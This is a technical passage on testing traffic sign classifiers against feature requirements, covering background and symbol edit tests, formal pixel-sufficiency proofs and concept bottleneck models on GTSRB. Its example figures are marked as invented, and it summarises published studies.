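Both averages can hide a violation of exclusion. Suppose the tester tries 20 backgrounds for each sign, and every sign changes class on exactly one of them. *U* is then 95% over all pairs of sign and background, but no sign keeps its class on all 20. The tester should also report the share of signs that keep their class on every background tried.

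Probabilities also barely change when the network is very confident. If the score for "50" is 10 points above that of its only serious rival, its probability is 99.995%. A new background that cuts this lead to 6 points removes 40% of it but lowers the probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point, to 99.75%. Exclusion forbids any change in the scores, so the tester should record the change in the lead as well.

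### Four edits to a speed limit sign

The table lists the edits for a 50 km/h limit. The last column follows from the feature table, where only the symbol is indispensable for this class.

| Edit | How to make it | Reading it tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | Cut the sign out along its mask and paste it onto another photograph, or onto plain grey | Exclusion with photographs, sufficiency with grey | Still "50" |
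| Recoloured sign | Change the hue of the rim's pixels and keep their brightness | Necessity of colour | None |
| Altered outline | Redraw the sign from a template with another outline | Necessity of shape | None |
| Exchanged symbol | Paste the digits 20 from a template over the digits 50 | Necessity of the symbol | "20" |

Recolouring the rim is the easiest change. The tester keeps each pixel's brightness to preserve the shadows and dirt. Replacing the digits takes more work because the new ones need the same tilt, blur and lighting as the rest of the photograph.

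The outline is the hardest feature to change on its own. If the tester turns a disc into a triangle of the same width, the parts of the disc outside the triangle disappear, and the tester has to invent the background behind them because the camera never recorded it. The tester can avoid this by turning a triangle into a disc instead, for example by covering a yield sign with a larger white disc with a red rim. The result is a "no vehicles" sign, which is a real class, and the edit hides some background but exposes none.

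A generative model, a network trained to produce images, can also make these edits. The tester marks the region to change and describes what should appear there. These models can produce a wide variety of edits quickly, but they may alter things outside the region. The tester can undo those changes by copying the original pixels back to the rest of the image.

For the stop sign, with its redundant outline and letters, the tester has to change each feature alone and then both together.

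### A results table, line by line

The numbers below are invented. They describe 200 photographs of 50 km/h signs, all of which the network classified correctly before the edits.

| Edit | Still "50" | Mean fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sign cut out and pasted back in place | 199 (99.5%) | 0.4 points |
| New background photograph | 192 (96%) | 3.6 points |
| Plain grey background | 178 (89%) | 10.1 points |
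| Digits replaced with a 50 from a template | 197 (98.5%) | 1.5 points |
| Digits replaced with a 20 from a template | 6 (3%) | 93 points |
| Red rim recoloured blue | 188 (94%) | 5.8 points |
| Disc replaced with an octagon | 170 (85%) | 14 points |

Pasting the sign back where it came from changes nothing covered by the requirement, so the one decision lost there can be put down to the cutting and pasting itself. With the new backgrounds, eight decisions were lost, seven more than that. Strictly speaking, the network violates exclusion. Whether seven in 200 is tolerable depends on the pass mark, but the tester should look at those images either way. If the background changed from a street to a wood in all of them, the network has probably learned a specific shortcut.

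Plain grey backgrounds hurt the network's performance more than photographs did. This could mean that the network needs some kind of background, or that it reacts badly to flat grey, which it never saw in training. The result is therefore weak evidence against sufficiency.

The template 50 is the control for the template 20. Pasting on the same number changes three decisions, while pasting on a different number changes 194, so the network clearly uses the digits. The tester should also check what the 194 decisions changed to. If 189 are now "20" and the other five are "30" or "80", the network misread a few pasted digits, which is a minor problem. The six that remained "50" are more worrying because the network must have used something other than the new digits, possibly a sticker on the sign or remains of the old digits at the edge of the patch.

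The last two rows show that this network uses colour to some extent and shape more. This doesn't count for or against the network, since the requirement allows it to use both features and the feature table doesn't make either mandatory. With these results, the network would pass on the symbol but would not meet strict exclusion on the background.

### Signs with no correct answer

Two of the edits in the table produced signs that don't exist, one with a blue rim and one with eight sides. A more extreme case is the roadworks symbol, a man digging, on a blue disc. In Germany this symbol belongs on a white triangle with a red rim, while blue discs carry orders such as "keep right". A classifier with 43 outputs has to choose one of them. If it chooses "roadworks", the symbol outweighed the shape and colour. If it chooses "keep right", the shape and colour outweighed the symbol.

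Neither choice is wrong, because the requirement doesn't rank the features and the feature table has no row for this combination. A conflicting sign can therefore help the engineers see which feature dominates, but it can't serve as a pass-or-fail test.

It can do so if the feature table includes rejection. The engineers add a row stating that any combination not listed elsewhere is "not a known sign", and they give the classifier a way to produce that answer, such as an extra class or a minimum probability. The correct answer for the blue roadworks sign is then "not a known sign", and a confident "roadworks" is an error.

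However, a classifier that rejects every unexpected colour will reject some real signs that have faded. Some odd combinations also appear on real signs. Electronic signs over German motorways, for example, show speed limits as light digits on a black field inside a red ring, which a table limited to painted signs would list as a conflict. The engineers should search for such cases before they add the row.

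### Background edits in 2020

Two 2020 studies show how background edits affect networks trained in the ordinary way. Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, tested 32 networks on 31,801 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of everyday images. They excluded photographs where the object filled less than 5% or more than 70% of the frame.

They first covered the object with a white patch, leaving only the background to indicate the class. A ResNet-18 that classified 74.3% of the original photographs correctly classified 0.89% of the patched ones correctly. The most accurate of the seven networks they list in detail, a very large ResNeXt, scored 87.4% on the originals and 5.88% on the backgrounds alone. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. They acknowledge that some of these successes occur because ImageNet's labels don't mark every object, so a photograph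 of several ants may still contain an ant after the patch is in place.

They then kept the object and replaced the background with white or with a texture. Accuracy fell sharply for all kinds of network, but less for the more accurate ones. Better networks were thus better both at using the background alone and at doing without it. This is possible because a network can learn to give the same answer from either the object or the background. A tester therefore needs both edits to find out whether a network can use the background and how much it depends on it.

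Sehwag and colleagues also reported the swap for two smaller collections:

| Collection | Original | White background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC12 | 95% | 75% | 46% |
| Caltech101 | 94% | 85% | 74% |

Both edits remove the original background, so the difference between the white and texture results must come from the replacement. On VOC12, that difference is 29 percentage points. A figure for "reliance on the background" therefore means little unless the tester also states what replaced the background.

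These results come from networks that are several generations old and from everyday objects, whose surroundings are far more informative than those of tightly cropped signs. The 2025 study of six synthetic sign datasets, in which random surroundings barely lowered accuracy, is a more recent guide for this task.

### The worst background

Sehwag and colleagues recommended that later work look for the worst background rather than a random one. Jin and Rinard did this for traffic signs in *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020). They call a classifier context-agnostic if, for any given object, the probability of each answer is the same against every background. This definition applies exclusion to the predicted class instead of the scores.

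One of Jin and Rinard's theorems, restated in terms of error rates, lets a tester without labels estimate how often the network is wrong. The tester places the same sign in front of two backgrounds drawn at random from one pool and compares the network's decisions. If the decisions differ in 4% of such pairs, the network's error rate over that pool is between 2% and 4%. The theorem assumes that the network classifies each sign correctly on more than half of the backgrounds. Jin and Rinard prove it for two classes, but the same bounds hold for 43 classes.

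The training method starts from 43 clean pictograms, one for each GTSRB class. The program tilts and blurs a pictogram, pastes it onto a background, and adjusts the pixels slightly to make the image harder for the network to recognise. After the network has trained on this image, the program reuses the whole image as the background for a sign of another class. For example, the network may have to recognise a 50 km/h sign pasted over a stop sign.

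This network classified 95.9% of the real GTSRB test photographs correctly, although it was trained without any real photographs. Training with plain random backgrounds gave 72.0%. In earlier work by others, training on 100,000 synthetic signs with realistic backgrounds gave 79.2%. Unrealistic but difficult backgrounds apparently improved accuracy more than realistic ones.

Jin and Rinard then compared the network trained on pictograms with one of the same design trained on the real GTSRB photographs. The network trained on photographs scored 98% on the GTSRB test set. They used the PGD attack from the 2023 audit but let it change only the background of the pictograms. With no limit on the changes, the accuracy of the network trained on photographs fell to zero, although every pixel of the sign stayed the same. The network trained on pictograms kept what they call passable accuracy.

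The pictogram network had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the same kind of images and on backgrounds altered by the same kind of attack. The other network did worse on the pictograms even before the attack. Still, its fall to zero is hard to attribute to these disadvantages alone, and it clearly violates exclusion, which the formula requires for *every* background.

But the backgrounds that caused it look like coloured noise, which no camera will record behind a sign. Most networks trained in the ordinary way would probably fail a requirement that covers every possible pattern of pixels. The engineers should state which backgrounds the requirement covers, for example photographs of German roads in daylight and at night, and treat deliberate attacks as a separate requirement. Jin and Rinard's network can also serve as a compliant control model that needs no masks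 for real photographs.

### Test images generated from the requirement

A tester can also generate whole images from the wording of a requirement. Mozumder and colleagues designed their if-then template for this purpose. Their method has three steps:

1. Label the training images with the terms in the glossary.
2. Select the images that satisfy a requirement's precondition, and use them to fine-tune Flux, a large model that generates images from text. This took between 50 and 85 minutes per requirement on one graphics processor.
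3. Give the precondition to the fine-tuned model as a prompt, generate 1,000 images, run the network under test on them and count the outputs that violate the postcondition.

The researchers applied the method to 19 requirements for handwritten digits, faces and driving scenes. According to separate classifiers, one for each glossary term, 91.9% of the generated images satisfied their precondition. The figure was lowest for driving scenes, at 82.3%. Two existing test generators, which cannot target a precondition, did far worse.

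The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements, even though the networks were accurate by the usual measure. The digit classifier, for example, scored 99.49% on its standard test set. One driving requirement, that a car shall slow down at a red or yellow light, failed very often. Mozumder and colleagues looked at the failures and found that the red light was usually far down the road. They suggested that a developer might fix the requirement instead of the network, for example by limiting it to lights within 25 metres.

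To check for false alarms, several of the authors inspected 30 failed images for each of the ten cases with the most failures. They judged all 300 realistic and estimated a false positive rate below 11.5% in every case. This rate is a share of all generated tests, not of the failures, so it can be low even when most of the failures are false alarms. For the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres, the rate was 11.3%, but all 30 inspected images wrongly showed a vehicle closer than that, so the network was right not to accelerate.

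Mozumder and colleagues traced the error, which had seemed to affect a tenth of the tests, to the images used to fine-tune the image generator. Many of these showed a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead. After they removed those images, one test in 1,000 failed, and its image also broke the precondition, so the fault had come entirely from the generator.

Generated images are also weak tests of a feature requirement because each one is new, so nothing is held fixed between an image of a 50 km/h sign in front of trees and one in front of a wall. The tester can compare the pass rates over 1,000 images of each, but the generator may have drawn blurrier digits in the images with trees. Editing the same photograph avoids this problem. Generated images are more useful for finding suspicious combinations, which the tester can then check with paired edits. For instance, Mozumder and colleagues suspected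 that gender played a part in the failures to detect eyeglasses in the face images. Their suspicion rests on a few printed examples, and they could have tested it by editing the faces.

### Is the network reacting to the edit?

The main objection to edit tests is that edited images are unlike real ones. Cutting leaves a seam around the sign, the light on the sign may not match the new scene, and pasted digits may be too sharp. If the decision changes, one of these artefacts may be the cause, not the feature. The gap between white and textured backgrounds in 2020 supports this objection.

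Artefacts don't affect all results equally. They tend to disturb decisions, so if a network keeps its answer through a clumsy background swap, that pass on exclusion is fairly safe. A fail is open to doubt, because the artefacts may have caused it. For necessity the reverse is true, because a changed decision counts as a pass. The tester can guard against this by replacing the symbol with another real one and counting only the answers that match it. An artefact might well turn "50" into something else, but it would rarely turn it into "20" every time the new digits are 20. Erasing the digits doesn't offer this protection, because it leaves no new answer to match.

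Control edits remove much of the remaining doubt. They use the same cutting and pasting but leave the feature unchanged, like the sign pasted back in place and the template 50 in the results table. The tester then compares the loss from the control edit with the loss from the real one. The control has to leave traces similar to those of the real edit, but a sign pasted back into its own photograph has almost no visible seam. A better control for swapping woods with streets is to swap one wood for another.

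Realism checks are a weaker defence. Mozumder and colleagues used a standard score that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Fine-tuning improved the score by 75% on average for digits and driving scenes, but by only 1.3% for faces, which Flux could already draw well. They also relied on human judgement, but people can miss what a network reacts to, such as the small pixel changes of a PGD attack. A tester could instead train a second network to tell edited photographs from untouched ones. If the second network does no better than chance, the edits probably leave few traces that a network could use.

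Rendered scenes avoid the seam. With software like that used to make Synset Signset Germany, the tester can render the same scene twice, with the same light, blur and camera position, and change only the digits or the surroundings. But every image is artificial, so the network should first reach roughly its usual accuracy on unedited renderings. Otherwise, the test measures how the network performs on computer graphics. For the few edits that matter most, a carmaker could also commission altered signs and photograph them on a test track.

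### Proving that some pixels are enough

However many backgrounds a tester tries, another one might change the decision. Formal methods replace the sample with a proof. The tester picks an image *x*, a set *S* of its pixels and a small number *ε*. The set is sufficient if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that agrees with *x* on *S* and differs from it by at most *ε* at every other pixel.

This resembles the sufficiency reading, but with "any small change" in place of a blank background. A program called a verifier tries to prove the statement by calculating limits on the scores for all permitted images at once.

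VeriX, which later work uses for comparison, looks for a small sufficient set of pixels by going through them in order. It frees one pixel at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the class could now change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, the pixel goes into the set. This takes many slow calls to the verifier, and the result depends on the order of the pixels.

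*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) releases many pixels together. Testing each pixel alone would not be safe, because two pixels that are harmless separately can change the class together. The method calculates the correct class's guaranteed lead over each rival and the most that each pixel could remove from that lead. If the lead is 10 points and three pixels could remove at most 4, 3 and 2, the method can release all three, since the total is 9. A fourth that could remove 2 has to stay fixed, because it would bring the total to 11. The program repeats the calculation as the set of fixed pixels shrinks. The limits are cautious, so the final set is always sufficient but may be larger than necessary. VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, can then trim it.

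The table gives the average number of fixed features and the time per image on GTSRB. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME is much faster. Boumazouza and colleagues write that it also consistently gives smaller sets. It does for their convolutional sign network and two digit networks, but not for their fully connected sign network. All four networks are tiny. The two sign networks distinguish only ten classes, with accuracies of 86% and 90%, so they are very different from the ResNet-18 in the audit. The permitted change, *ε*, was also tiny at 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to full brightness.

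Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, argue that a proof should focus on dangerous mistakes. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is much worse than mistaking it for "no passing". Their method, ViTaX, takes the dangerous class as an input and ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that class's score. It then finds the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary by *ε* without making the dangerous class score higher than the correct one. It uses binary search, so it needs few calls to the verifier.

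On a GTSRB network, ViTaX returned 31 features on average in 47 seconds, compared with 765 in 1,536 seconds for VeriX. The times can be compared fairly, but the set sizes can't, because VeriX holds its set fixed and varies the rest of the image, while ViTaX does the reverse. A small set from VeriX means that little of the image is needed for the decision, whereas a small set from ViTaX can mean that the network is fragile, because the guarantee fails once the next pixel varies too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust network produces a large set, yet they count smaller sets as better in their results table.

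The location of the pixel set is more informative than its size. For a "straight ahead" sign with "turn right" as the feared class, ViTaX marked the side of the arrow's shaft where the arrowhead would be on a "turn right" sign. This is a feature of the sign, and the right one for comparing the two classes. But the guarantee covers only one image, one set of pixels and one feared class, and the paper gives no rule for choosing *ε*.

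### From pixels to colour and symbol

A tester could use the same verifiers to check something closer to the requirement by fixing all the pixels in the sign's mask and letting the whole background vary, rather than searching for a small set. If *ε* covered the full range of brightness, a proof would establish that no background changes the class of that image. With their attack, Jin and Rinard found backgrounds that do, which suggests that no such proof exists for most ordinary networks. With *ε* at 0.01, a proof is more likely to succeed, but it covers only backgrounds that look the same as the original, which excludes replacing trees with a wall.

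Colour and symbol are harder still, because a limit on each pixel cannot require pixels to change together. Turning a red rim blue changes hundreds of pixels by a large amount in the same direction. If *ε* is large enough to include the blue rim, it also includes every kind of speckle and smear, which will almost certainly make the proof fail, while a smaller *ε* excludes the blue rim.

For colour, the tester may be able to get around this by describing the edit with a single number *t*, which runs from 0 for the red rim to 1 for the blue one, and having the verifier cover every image *x* + *t*(*x*_blue − *x*) in between. Boumazouza and colleagues limit the change at individual pixels, as do Wang and colleagues, and neither group attempts this. The proof would also cover only one shade of blue on one photograph.

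The symbol has no such path. An image halfway between a 50 and a 20 is a double exposure of both, and nobody has written a formula for the many sizes, tilts and degrees of wear that "the digits 50" covers. Mozumder and colleagues had the same problem with "in the same lane", which would have to cover dashed and solid lines, worn paint, bends and changing light, so they trained a generative model on examples of each feature. This provides test images but no proof.

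## Classifiers built from shape, colour and symbol

Edits and proofs treat the classifier as a closed box, so the tester has to infer from its answers whether colour or symbol mattered. Engineers can instead build a classifier that first outputs the sign's shape, colour and symbol, then derives the class from those outputs alone. Testing the feature requirement then means checking the outputs and the rule that combines them. The rule is easy to check against the feature table, but the outputs are harder to check because the classifier can correctly output "triangular" while relying on the wrong pixels.

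### From image to concepts to class

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older design of this kind for modern networks. A concept is a named feature, such as "triangular" or "red border". A concept predictor *g* turns the image *x* into a concept vector, a list with one number per concept. A class predictor *f* turns that vector into a class without receiving the image, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training requires concept labels as well as class labels. For traffic signs, the feature table supplies the concept labels.

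Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

| Training | Concept predictor | Class predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Learns to output the true concepts | Learns from the true concepts |
| Sequential | Learns to output the true concepts | Learns afterwards from the predicted concepts |
| Joint | Learns together with the class predictor | Learns together with the concept predictor |

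Joint training minimises the class error plus *λ* times the concept error. It produces an ordinary network when *λ* is near zero and approaches sequential training when *λ* is very large.

On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of images. Joint training came closest, at 19.9%, followed by independent training at 24.0% and sequential training at 24.3%. But joint training is the riskiest choice for a feature requirement, because training to reduce the class error also changes the concept outputs and can push them away from their labels. In one joint model trained with a low *λ* to grade knee X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse.

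Koh and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on the background. For training, they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, and for testing they shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network's error was 62.7%, while the concept models' errors were between 48.2% and 49.6%. They explain that a concept such as a wing colour occurs in many species, so it appears against many backgrounds in training.

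This explanation holds for only some sign features. A red border appears on more than half of the GTSRB classes, but the leaping deer appears on only one. If trees often appear with the wild-animals sign, they appear just as often with the deer. The design therefore offers the least protection for symbols that belong to a single class.

### A roadworks sign, step by step

Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a concept model for GTSRB. They described its 43 classes with 43 concepts (the equal numbers are a coincidence) in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. A roadworks sign has four of these concepts. With invented probabilities, the model would process one as follows:

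1. The concept predictor outputs 0.98 for "white", 0.97 for "red border", 0.99 for "triangular", 0.91 for "construction site" and less than 0.1 for everything else.
2. The model rounds each probability at 0.5, which leaves four ones and 39 zeros.
3. The class predictor receives this vector and answers "roadworks".

If the probability for "construction site" were 0.4, rounding would leave a white triangle with a red border and no symbol. This is the vector for a yield sign, because the concept "triangular" does not specify which way the triangle points. This happened with one real photograph in the study, which the model classified as a yield sign. An ordinary network would have made the same mistake without showing that it had missed the symbol.

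### Accuracy and agreement with the concepts

The study's example was a motorway assistant that controls the car in construction zones. When it recognises a roadworks sign, it hands control back to the driver, so a missed sign is the dangerous error.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues used sequential training. Their concept predictor was an EfficientNet V2, a convolutional network already trained on other images. Their class predictor was a small network with two hidden layers. They compared the concept model with an ordinary network with the concept predictor's architecture, and trained each 50 times from different random starting values. In the table, precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of a class's images that the network assigns to that class, both averaged over the classes.

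| Measure | Concept model, average | Ordinary network, average | Concept model, best | Ordinary network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

The average error rate nearly tripled, from 0.94% to 2.66%, and recall on roadworks signs fell by about two percentage points on average. The best concept model missed only one roadworks sign, but it was the best of 50 runs, so a typical run would do worse. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss partly to rounding the concepts, but they did not report results without rounding that would confirm this.

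They then compared the concepts with the classes on all 12,630 test images:

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Class wrong | 0 | 285 |

They call this agreement internal coherence. The zero confirms at most 43 correct answers, not 12,288, because every image of a class with all its concepts right gives the class predictor the same vector. Having only one valid vector per class also makes the class predictor easy to check. A tester can run it on all 43 valid vectors, then change each of the 43 concepts in each vector in turn to see which concepts the rule needs for each class. That takes at most 1,849 further runs, and fewer in practice because some changes produce the same vector.

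Costa de Araujo and colleagues consider the 57 images particularly worrying because the model got the class right but the stated reasons wrong. In their example, the model correctly identified the end of an 80 km/h limit but also reported a red border that the sign lacks, perhaps because of the dark background. Such a mistake may be harmless, because a vector with one mistake can still be closer to the right class than to any other. But sequential training lets the class predictor learn to rely on the concept predictor's mistakes. If dark backgrounds regularly produced a false "red border" on this sign, the class predictor could learn to use it to identify the class. Independent training would prevent this, because it trains the class predictor only on true concepts.

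### Measuring errors by their concepts

The study proposes measuring how severe a failure is by the Hamming distance between the predicted and true vectors, which is the number of wrong concepts. The distance was 7 for a badly degraded photograph of an ice warning that the model labelled "keep right", and 3 for a partly hidden priority-road sign that it labelled "no entry". The distance is useful for finding difficult images, but it doesn't measure danger. The roadworks sign labelled "yield" had a distance of only 1, although it is the error this assistant most needs to avoid.

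Costa de Araujo and colleagues also propose rules that a monitor could enforce while the car is driving. The model must predict exactly one main colour and one shape, and at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. The rules would catch one of the three misclassified photographs printed in the paper, a priority-road sign whose prediction breaks two rules because the model found neither its colour nor its shape. The other two predictions break no rules, since their vectors describe real signs.

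### The safety argument

The purpose of these measures is to support a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Costa de Araujo and colleagues start from an existing template for machine learning. Its top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements, and claims about the specification, data, design, testing and operation support it. They argue that concepts strengthen four of these:

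| Claim | What the concepts add | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is adequate | An explicit list of features for each class | The list does not mention the background |
| The design suits the task | A middle layer that engineers can read and constrain | The concept predictor is still a black box, as the paper concedes |
| Tests demonstrate the required performance | Separate requirements for individual concepts | High recall does not show what a concept output responds to |
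| The system detects problems in operation | Rules that flag implausible vectors | An error that describes another real sign passes |

The third row is the most useful for a feature requirement. The study begins with "Roadwork signs shall be detected" and refines it into minimum values for precision and recall. It adds a minimum recall for each of the sign's four concepts, so an engineer can trace a failure to the sign's colour, shape or symbol. The paper does not specify the minimum values.

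But a "construction site" output could have perfect recall because it responds to the barriers beside the road, and the study did not test for this. Its claim to bridge the gap between specified and learned behaviour therefore holds for the step from concepts to class, but only partly for the step from image to concepts.

### A separate network for each concept

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) split the concept predictor into independent networks. They trained one ResNet-18 for each concept and combined the outputs afterwards.

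Before training any modules, they counted how many concepts separate each pair of classes. "Yield" was only one concept away from most warning triangles, which is why the roadworks sign was misread. They split "triangular" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which increased this distance from one to three. In simulations with up to 5% wrong concept labels, accuracy on yield signs fell much less after the split, while accuracy on other classes barely changed.

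The same count reveals a problem with speed limits. The concepts record only which digits are present, so 20 has "0" and "2", while 120 has "0", "1" and "2". If the module for "1" fails to detect that digit, the classifier reads a limit of 120 as 20, and none of the proposed rules would flag the error.

Heidemann and colleagues compared three ways to combine the 44 modules. The nearest-centroid method needs no training and chooses the class whose listed concepts are closest to the modules' outputs. A decision tree learns a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest combines many such trees. The researchers tried each method with rounded outputs and with the original values between 0 and 1.

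| Method | Accuracy, rounded outputs | Accuracy, original outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 96.01% | 97.66% |
| Decision tree | 96.27% | 96.10% |
| Random forest | 96.53% | 97.04% |

The simplest method did best with the original, unrounded outputs, probably because rounding discards useful information. If the symbol output for a roadworks sign falls just below 0.5, rounding turns the sign's vector into an upright triangle with no symbol, which is equally close to most of the warning signs. Without rounding, an output of 0.4 for "construction site" still breaks the tie.

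Modules can also learn from different datasets. Heidemann and colleagues retrained four weak modules with signs from Belgian, Arabic and African collections. The module for an arrow pointing to the lower left, for example, improved from 84.5% to 89.2% in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with and without the concept. The retraining raised class accuracy from 97.66% to 97.83%, or about 21 more correct images. The other 40 modules did not change, so their earlier test results remain valid, which matters for a safety case.

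The modular design needs 44 networks, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one. The paper gives no accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained under the same conditions, so it does not establish whether the modular design reduces accuracy.

### Finding concepts in a finished network

A carmaker may have a finished network that it doesn't want to replace. TCAV can test such a network for sensitivity to a concept without retraining it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method. To test whether "red" matters for the 50 km/h class, a tester would take these steps:

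1. Collect images that show the concept and random images for comparison. In one case, 30 images of each concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the numbers that a chosen layer produces.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards "red".
4. For each image *x* of a 50 km/h sign, compute the sensitivity *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*. Here *a*(*x*) is the image's activations, and *h* gives the score for "50" as a function of them. If *S* is positive, a small step towards "red" raises the score.
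5. Compute the TCAV score, the share of these images for which *S* is positive.

Even a meaningless set of examples produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues test for significance. They repeat the procedure with new random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. If it doesn't, they discard the concept.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They wrote captions such as "cab" into photographs, varied how often the caption was correct and trained four networks. Accuracy on images without captions showed how far each network relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed this accuracy closely. Fifty people who judged the same question from heatmaps were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the later planted-block experiments of *Hide and Seek*, however, TCAV followed the networks' reliance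 poorly.

If "red" scores 0.9 for the 50 km/h class, a step towards "red" would raise the class score in 90% of the images. The 0.9 does not measure the size of the increase, because only the sign of *S* counts. It also does not establish that the red is on the traffic sign, or that the network would change its answer if the rim were blue. If the example images are all prohibition signs, the vector may represent round outlines as much as redness.

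A tester can reduce this last problem with a relative version of TCAV, which separates two concepts from each other, such as red and blue rims on the same signs, instead of separating one concept from random images. The classifier's accuracy in step 3 does not show that the network uses the concept either. Kim and colleagues could recover colours accurately from every layer, which shows only that the information was available. For a feature requirement, TCAV is better suited to screening. If "trees" has a significant score for the wild-animals class, the tester should then run an edit test that replaces the trees.

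### Information leakage

A concept model makes its decision from named outputs, but those outputs can encode information other than the concepts they are named after. Suppose the "triangular" output is 0.99 for roadworks signs and 0.93 for wild-animals signs. Both signs are triangular and both values round to 1, so concept accuracy is perfect. A class predictor that receives the unrounded values can still use the difference to tell the signs apart. If trees behind the wild-animals sign cause the lower value, the background has influenced the decision through an output labelled as shape.

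Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly affect the model's performance. The paper's test starts with the concepts least related to the class and adds the others step by step. At each step, it compares how well the learned outputs and the true concepts predict the class. If the learned outputs do better, they contain information about the class that the true concepts do not.

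Other work measures the same excess with mutual information, *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), where *Ĉ* is the predicted concept, *C* the true one and *Y* the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this excess for four designs, using one training run of each. It was 0.052 for the standard concept model and 0.098 for a version that represents each concept by several numbers. The ECBM design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore evidence of compliance only if the concepts determine the class.

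Some traffic-sign models have a similar bypass. Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, tested several ways of linking concepts to class on GTSRB. In their most accurate model, the class depended on both the concepts and the image, so the concepts could be correct and still have little effect on the predicted class. They used the concepts as a check, rejecting any prediction unless the predicted class was the only one that fitted the concepts. Accuracy rose from 98.04% to 99.35% on the accepted images, but the model rejected 11.72% of all images. That rejection rate might be acceptable for a display that can stay blank.

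The usual remedy for leakage through decimals is to round the outputs, as Costa de Araujo and colleagues did. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an ad hoc way to limit the information that passes through. Rounding works for the "triangular" example, where both values become 1, but a false "red border" that appears only on dark backgrounds would still get through. In Heidemann and colleagues' results, rounding lowered performance by 1.65 percentage points with nearest centroids and 0.51 with random forests, but did not lower it with decision trees.

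### A concept output can also use the background

Rounding can't help if a concept predictor gets the right answer from the wrong part of the image. This is a serious possibility in GTSRB because every image takes its concept labels from its class. A concept predictor could recognise the wild-animals class by the trees in the background and output "white", "red border", "triangular" and "animal". Its concept accuracy on similar photographs would be perfect even though the explanation was false.

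Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found evidence of this kind of error in bird photographs in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024). They blacked out either the body part that a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the average change in the concept output on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was almost the same for the relevant part (0.113) as for the unrelated one (0.107). In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden, and they attribute this prediction to the colour of the body or head. The difference was larger for everyday objects, at 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for the unrelated one.

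Correlated concepts make such substitutions easy. Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept is strongly enough correlated with others, a predictor can nearly always get it right using only those others. "Octagonal" and "letters STOP" are an extreme case, since they always appear together in GTSRB. Heidemann and colleagues' module for the stop symbol had a balanced accuracy of 99.996%, but it could have achieved that by responding to the octagon.

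Separate modules don't prevent this by themselves, but they make it easier to fix. Engineers can give the "octagonal" module octagons without letters and leave the rest of the model alone. Kronenberger and Haselhoff took a similar approach by adding synthetic signs in combinations that don't exist on the road, which made up about 39% of their data. Because the priority-road sign is the only yellow square in GTSRB, they generated squares in other colours. Raman and colleagues' results support this approach, since concept outputs became more stable when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) proposes deriving each concept from its most relevant image region, which may also help.

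### Testing each concept output

None of these measures guarantees that a concept output responds only to its own feature, so the tester should apply the background tests to every output. Background shares and edit tests both work with "triangular" in place of a class. The table gives the required behaviour under edits to a roadworks sign:

| Concept output | Should change with | Should not change with |
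|---|---|---|
| Red border | The rim's colour | Outline, symbol, background |
| Triangular | The outline | Colours, symbol, background |
| Construction site | The symbol | Colours, outline, background |

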